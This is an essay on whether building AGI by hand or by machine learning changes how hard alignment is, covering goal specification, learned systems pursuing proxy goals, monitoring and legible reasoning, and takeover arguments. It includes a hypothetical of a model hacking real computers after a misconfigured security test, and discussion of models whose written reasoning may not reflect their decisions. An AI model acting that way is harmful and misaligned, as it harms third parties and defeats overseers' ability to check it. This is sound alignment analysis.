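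An agent that solved the problem completely would still pass on any mistakes in its original goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, each proof compares expected utilities, whose definition the agent takes as given. If that definition omits theft from a list of harms, or counts only atoms of type 6, even a perfectly trustworthy successor will inherit the error.

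## Whether the route to AGI determines how hard alignment is

In an essay on friendly AI, Yudkowsky warned designers against choosing the wrong target and against assuming that a system will keep working outside the conditions in which they tested it. The philosopher Colin Allen replied in the same 2012 book that this advice was about as practical as the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He argued that engineers start from a platform as well as a target, and that different platforms probably fail in different ways. Superhuman AI that came from explicit, top-down reasoning might therefore pose different risks from AI that came from implicit, bottom-up processes.

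Allen didn't say which route would be safer. The answer may vary from one part of the problem to another, because aligning an AI system involves several jobs:

- stating a goal worth pursuing
- getting the system to pursue that goal
- checking that it does
- keeping the goal intact as the system changes
- having enough time to correct mistakes

Nobody has built AGI by hand, so any comparison with learned systems is partly hypothetical. But for each job, we can still ask how much of the difficulty comes from how people build the system, and how much would arise with any sufficiently capable machine.

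### Stating the goal

In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the first job with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom's only goal is a full cauldron. When it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that to 99.99 percent, and the goal includes no penalty for a wet floor. The goal leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, and a complete list would be very long.

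A language model that someone asks to fill a pot doesn't normally plan to flood the kitchen. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic than they had been. He distinguished three achievements:

1. An AI understands what people value.
2. People have a function they can consult, which tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
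3. An AI tries to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares had always expected a superintelligence to manage the first, and he agreed that the third was unsolved. But he thought they had also treated the second as hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly achieved it. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

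If he is right, the programmer of a household robot no longer needs a definition of harm with exceptions for surgery and clauses about theft. A much shorter rule might do:

```
(implies
  (languageModelRates ?ACT HarmfulToPeople)
  (forbidden ?ACT))
```

The rule is short because the language model supplies the details. Using the model also makes the robot a hybrid system. The advantage comes from learning, but a symbolic program can gain it by including a learned model.

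Soares replied that the hard part is finding a concept that remains good when a powerful system searches for the best way to satisfy it, not answering ethical questions as well as a person does. Suppose the language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A robot that considers ten plans will almost never come across such a mistake, but a system that searches a billion will come across about a thousand, and it may choose one that scores well on its other goals.

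Barnett thought it was inconsistent to demand better-than-human judgement, because Yudkowsky's early essays had asked only for the judgements a person would make. He challenged Soares to name something future models would be unable to do. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with certain ideas about what superintelligent machines should do, such as working out what humanity would want after careful reflection. He admitted that this prediction was only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

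One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. Because it did, developers can use that ability while their systems are still weak enough to correct.

Barnett has the better case about ordinary goals, which are much easier to state to a language model than to define by hand. But nobody has shown that a model's answers stay reliable under the kind of search Soares described. A hand-written definition would have the same weakness, and it would probably be worse.

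### Getting a system to pursue it

Soares estimates that choosing a worthwhile goal is less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky think the larger job is getting any chosen goal into a system. This is simple in a classical symbolic planner, because the programmer writes the goal where the planner reads it, but a neural network has no such place. Yudkowsky told Barnett that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into the part that makes predictions, and that a system could predict human approval very well without wanting it.

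Some readers reframed the dispute as one about how much information it takes to specify a goal. Suppose spelling out human values from scratch would take a million bits. If the system already has the right concept, people only need to pick it out from the others, which takes about 30 bits for a billion concepts. Barnett endorsed a summary along these lines, in which the whole message could be "call GPT and ask it what is good". A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky and Soares answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is also very short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment.

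Other readers found this comparison unfair because a person on the phone would think more slowly than the AI and know little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. This is a good objection, but a short message has another problem. "What people want" and "what people approve of when asked" might each take about 30 bits to pick out, and they agree in nearly every case a trainer can check. Training on those cases gives developers no assurance that they have got the first rather than the second.

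Soares (2018) makes a related comparison with evolution in *2018 Update*. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced minds that enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, developers who reward a network for good results might get a system that pursues something that only correlated with good results during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares popularised the idea that modern AI is "grown, not crafted" with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The condition about techniques makes this partly a claim about the route to AGI.

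Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, thought growing AI might help because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Pope (2023) is also more optimistic in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and expects methods for aligning current machine learning to carry over to more capable systems.

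In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one reader asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences. He saw the open question as whether powerful models would do so robustly, meaning they would have no competing concerns, would apply their values correctly in new situations, and would not break down under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could stop users from tricking models into dropping their restrictions, without relying on extra filters.

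Kovarik's test is useful because it doesn't require settling what it means for a model to care. It also tests the weakest point in Collier's argument. A model trained on human writing will learn a great deal about decency, but it will also learn how people lie and cheat, and training has to make it favour decency even when someone is trying to make it behave badly.

Symbolic AI, like neural AI, can be grown rather than crafted. Lenat could read EURISKO's rules, but the program kept them according to their scores, which led to the heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A symbolic AGI that gained its abilities by trying out millions of rules and keeping the successful ones would share much of the problem Soares describes, while one whose programmers had chosen every rule would largely avoid it.

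### Checking the goal

If training can instil the wrong goal, developers need a way to detect it. In 2018 Soares expected that any AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made those systems much more robust. For this reason, MIRI had been looking since 2017 for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. It wanted a method that worked on as wide a range of problems but was transparent from the start. MIRI did not expect this method to be as fast or efficient as machine learning, and Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

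The researchers didn't want to go back to Cyc either. One of their aims was to find parts of thinking that could be very transparent "without being GOFAI". They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and kept the technical details private.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, later described the final push as the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

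MIRI's failure is evidence that a transparent alternative is hard to find, but it was a small test. MIRI spent about $7.7 million on everything it did in 2020, including moving its staff during the pandemic. Cyc cost far more over its lifetime and didn't produce AGI, but it wasn't trying to replace gradient descent. Because MIRI kept its methods private, outsiders can't tell whether another team might succeed where MIRI failed.

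A readable design would also help after something went wrong. Suppose a company tells a language model to break into a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to the real internet. The model might follow its instructions, ignore signs that the network is real, and break into other people's computers.

A symbolic planner could make the same mistake if someone had entered this:

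```
(isa CurrentNetwork SimulatedNetwork)
```

Its reasoning from the false entry could be valid, and it would carry on unless it had rules for weighing evidence against its instructions. Afterwards, though, an investigator could find the entry and every step that depended on it. With a language model, investigators can read what it wrote while working, but they can't be sure that this text reflects how it reached its decision. Of the five jobs, hand-building would help most with checking, as long as the system stays small enough for people to follow.

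### Keeping the goal and correcting mistakes

Neither route automatically protects a goal when the system changes. A hand-written goal can lose its meaning when the system adopts a new theory of the world, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a system that requires a proof before it trusts a successor. A company that retrains a language model avoids this obstacle because it doesn't require a proof, but it may alter the model's goals without noticing. The underlying problem is much the same on both routes, although the failures look different, as Allen suspected.

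The last job affects how much the others matter. Let t be the probability that people have enough time and control to fix whatever they get wrong, and let q be the probability that they get everything else right on the first attempt. If corrections always work, the chance of success is t + (1 − t)q. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 10 percent for a learned AGI and 40 percent for a hand-built one.

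| Chance of having time to correct mistakes | Success with a learned AGI | Success with a hand-built AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 91 percent | 94 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 46 percent |

The route hardly matters when people can correct their mistakes, but when they can't, the hand-built system is more than twice as likely to turn out well. Two people who agree about how opaque neural networks are could therefore still disagree about how dangerous that makes them, if one expects gradual progress and the other a sudden takeoff.

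The route may also affect how much time there is to solve alignment. Training a large neural network takes a lot of computing power, which governments could in principle monitor. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's governance team studies how to do this, including how to verify what people use AI chips for. A hand-built AGI might not need a large training run. If the last missing piece were a clever idea, a small group might add it and run the system on computers it already owned. Although the system would be easier to read than a neural network, people outside the group would have a harder time noticing it.

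Slow hand entry of knowledge would give people plenty of warning, but a system that kept improving that slowly would probably not be the first to reach AGI. The amount of warning depends mainly on how fast a system improves as it nears AGI, and neither route determines that speed.

### Routes through the brain

Besides hand-built and learned systems, Nick Bostrom considers whole brain emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014). This means scanning a human brain in great detail and running a copy of it on a computer. Engineers would not need to define human values for the copy, because it would start with the motives of the person scanned, and they could choose someone they trusted. However, the emulation might change once it could edit itself, and people would still have to align other kinds of AI later.

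Bostrom also worried that research on emulation might produce what he calls neuromorphic AI along the way. Engineers who understood only some of the brain's mechanisms might combine them with other software. The result could lack both human motives and a clear design, and he thought it might well be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from first principles. His comparison suggests that partial understanding can be dangerous if it is enough to build a working system but not enough to predict its goals.

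Steven Byrnes expects researchers to reach AGI through a design that works like the brain. He finds it hard to say whether such an AGI would be easier to align than one based on current methods, because he can't picture any other route reaching AGI without converging on this one. He imagines a system with two main parts. One learns a model of the world from scratch, with unlabeled concepts. The other supplies rewards, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do in people.

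According to Byrnes, the circuits that produce innate human reactions are relatively simple. He gives his highest priority rating to finding the circuits behind human social instincts, which he thinks lead to moral feelings as a child learns. If researchers understood these circuits, they might be able to write something similar for an AGI. They would then build a small but crucial part of the system by hand and let the rest learn.

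This would be a sensible division of labour, because nobody would have to type in common sense. But the hand-written part would have to reward the right things in a world model that the programmers could not read. Byrnes gives the same top rating to proving anything about what the entries in such a model mean, and he doesn't know how to do it.

### Did the early arguments assume symbolic AI?

Much of alignment theory is older than modern neural networks, and some critics think it was about symbolic AI. They say that early writers imagined a machine that follows explicit goals with perfect logic, realised that nobody can write goals without loopholes, and concluded that alignment was almost hopeless. In their view, people remained pessimistic even after symbolic AI had gone out of date.

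Collier made a version of this charge in her review, writing that the systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were hand-coded and the 2025 book is about neural networks, yet the conclusions are the same. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* recalled that as late as about 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky considered symbolic AI more likely than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to lead to AGI.

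Another commenter thought this was made up, because it conflicts with Yudkowsky's 2008 verdict on GOFAI. In January 2026 the first commenter found the old Facebook exchanges, admitted in a correction to having misremembered important details, and told readers to treat the original comment's recollections as unreliable. So there is no good evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in those years.

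He did misjudge neural networks, and has since said so. Before they took off, he expected milestones such as mastering Go to come from methods that were neither GOFAI nor neural networks. He favoured designs that their makers understood in detail. His early safety arguments were often about such machines, which were explicit but quite unlike Cyc.

Sabien said that, as he understood Yudkowsky's view, the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Any system capable enough to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, whatever its architecture. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even if people built the machine from parts they thoroughly understood, and neural networks have turned out to be worse than that. Sabien compared Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about architecture to failing to predict the individual moves of Stockfish,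 a chess program far stronger than any human player, while knowing that it will win.

This is a good defence of some early arguments. If a powerful search finds the gaps in an imperfect goal, it makes no difference whether the search runs on rules or on a neural network. The comparison with evolution fits learned systems better than hand-built ones, because developers of learned systems select for results, as evolution does.

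Other arguments hold up less well today. In his 2017 talk, Soares drew one component that works out a good objective and another that maximises it. A language model has no obvious parts like these. One reader of Barnett observed that in the older picture, designers build an AGI from parts that are good at abstract reasoning, and the AGI works out human values only once it is built. Designers now start with parts that already contain much of the knowledge of human values, and can in principle point to it.

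The chess comparison also assumes that an AI would be in conflict with humanity, which Sabien needs to show. Stockfish tries to beat its opponent because its programmers gave it that goal. A very capable AI would probably win a conflict with humanity, but whether there would be one depends on the AI's goals, which could be affected by how people build it.

Yudkowsky thinks the route makes some difference. In reply to Barnett, he said the rise of deep learning had made him much less optimistic about success because it is so opaque. Language models had made him slightly more optimistic, because developers might find a way to make sentences in ordinary human language central to how an AI thinks. Overall, he thinks alignment would have been hard on any route and is harder on this one. That view is consistent, but it means evidence about current systems has to count. If training turns out to control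 goals much better than he expects, answering that the problem was always hard isn't enough.

### Whether anyone can still choose

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for studying how to align the kind of AI that people were already building. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built with existing techniques, without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. Such an AGI might arrive soon and leave little time to prepare. Researchers could also run experiments on existing techniques, which they couldn't do with a design nobody had thought of yet. Finding that the techniques were impossible to align would also be useful, because it would strengthen the case for companies and governments to agree on a different course.

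Christiano's bet has turned out better than MIRI's. The most capable systems are learned, and they improved quickly while the search for a transparent alternative stalled. This shows that he was right about which systems would need aligning, but it doesn't show that anyone will manage to align them.

A company that wants a safer route to AGI would now struggle to take one alone. Soares said that MIRI's alternative was not meant to compete with machine learning on efficiency or ease of use. A company that adopted such a method would probably fall behind its rivals, and its caution would then have little effect on the systems that matter most.

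Governments could change this by agreeing to stop. MIRI had given up most of its technical research by about 2022. It now argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence, and in 2025 it published a draft agreement. A halt would give people time to look for a better way to build AI, and Soares blamed lack of time for part of MIRI's earlier failure.

Developers who keep using neural networks still have some smaller choices. One of Barnett's readers suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read, and thought that such systems would often perform as well as others or better. MIRI had tried something similar in its Visible Thoughts Project. The method would provide some of the legibility that symbolic AI promised, without anyone having to write the knowledge by hand. But it protects people only if the model actually does its reasoning in the text, and a developer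 who found that a model worked better without the method would have a strong incentive to drop it.
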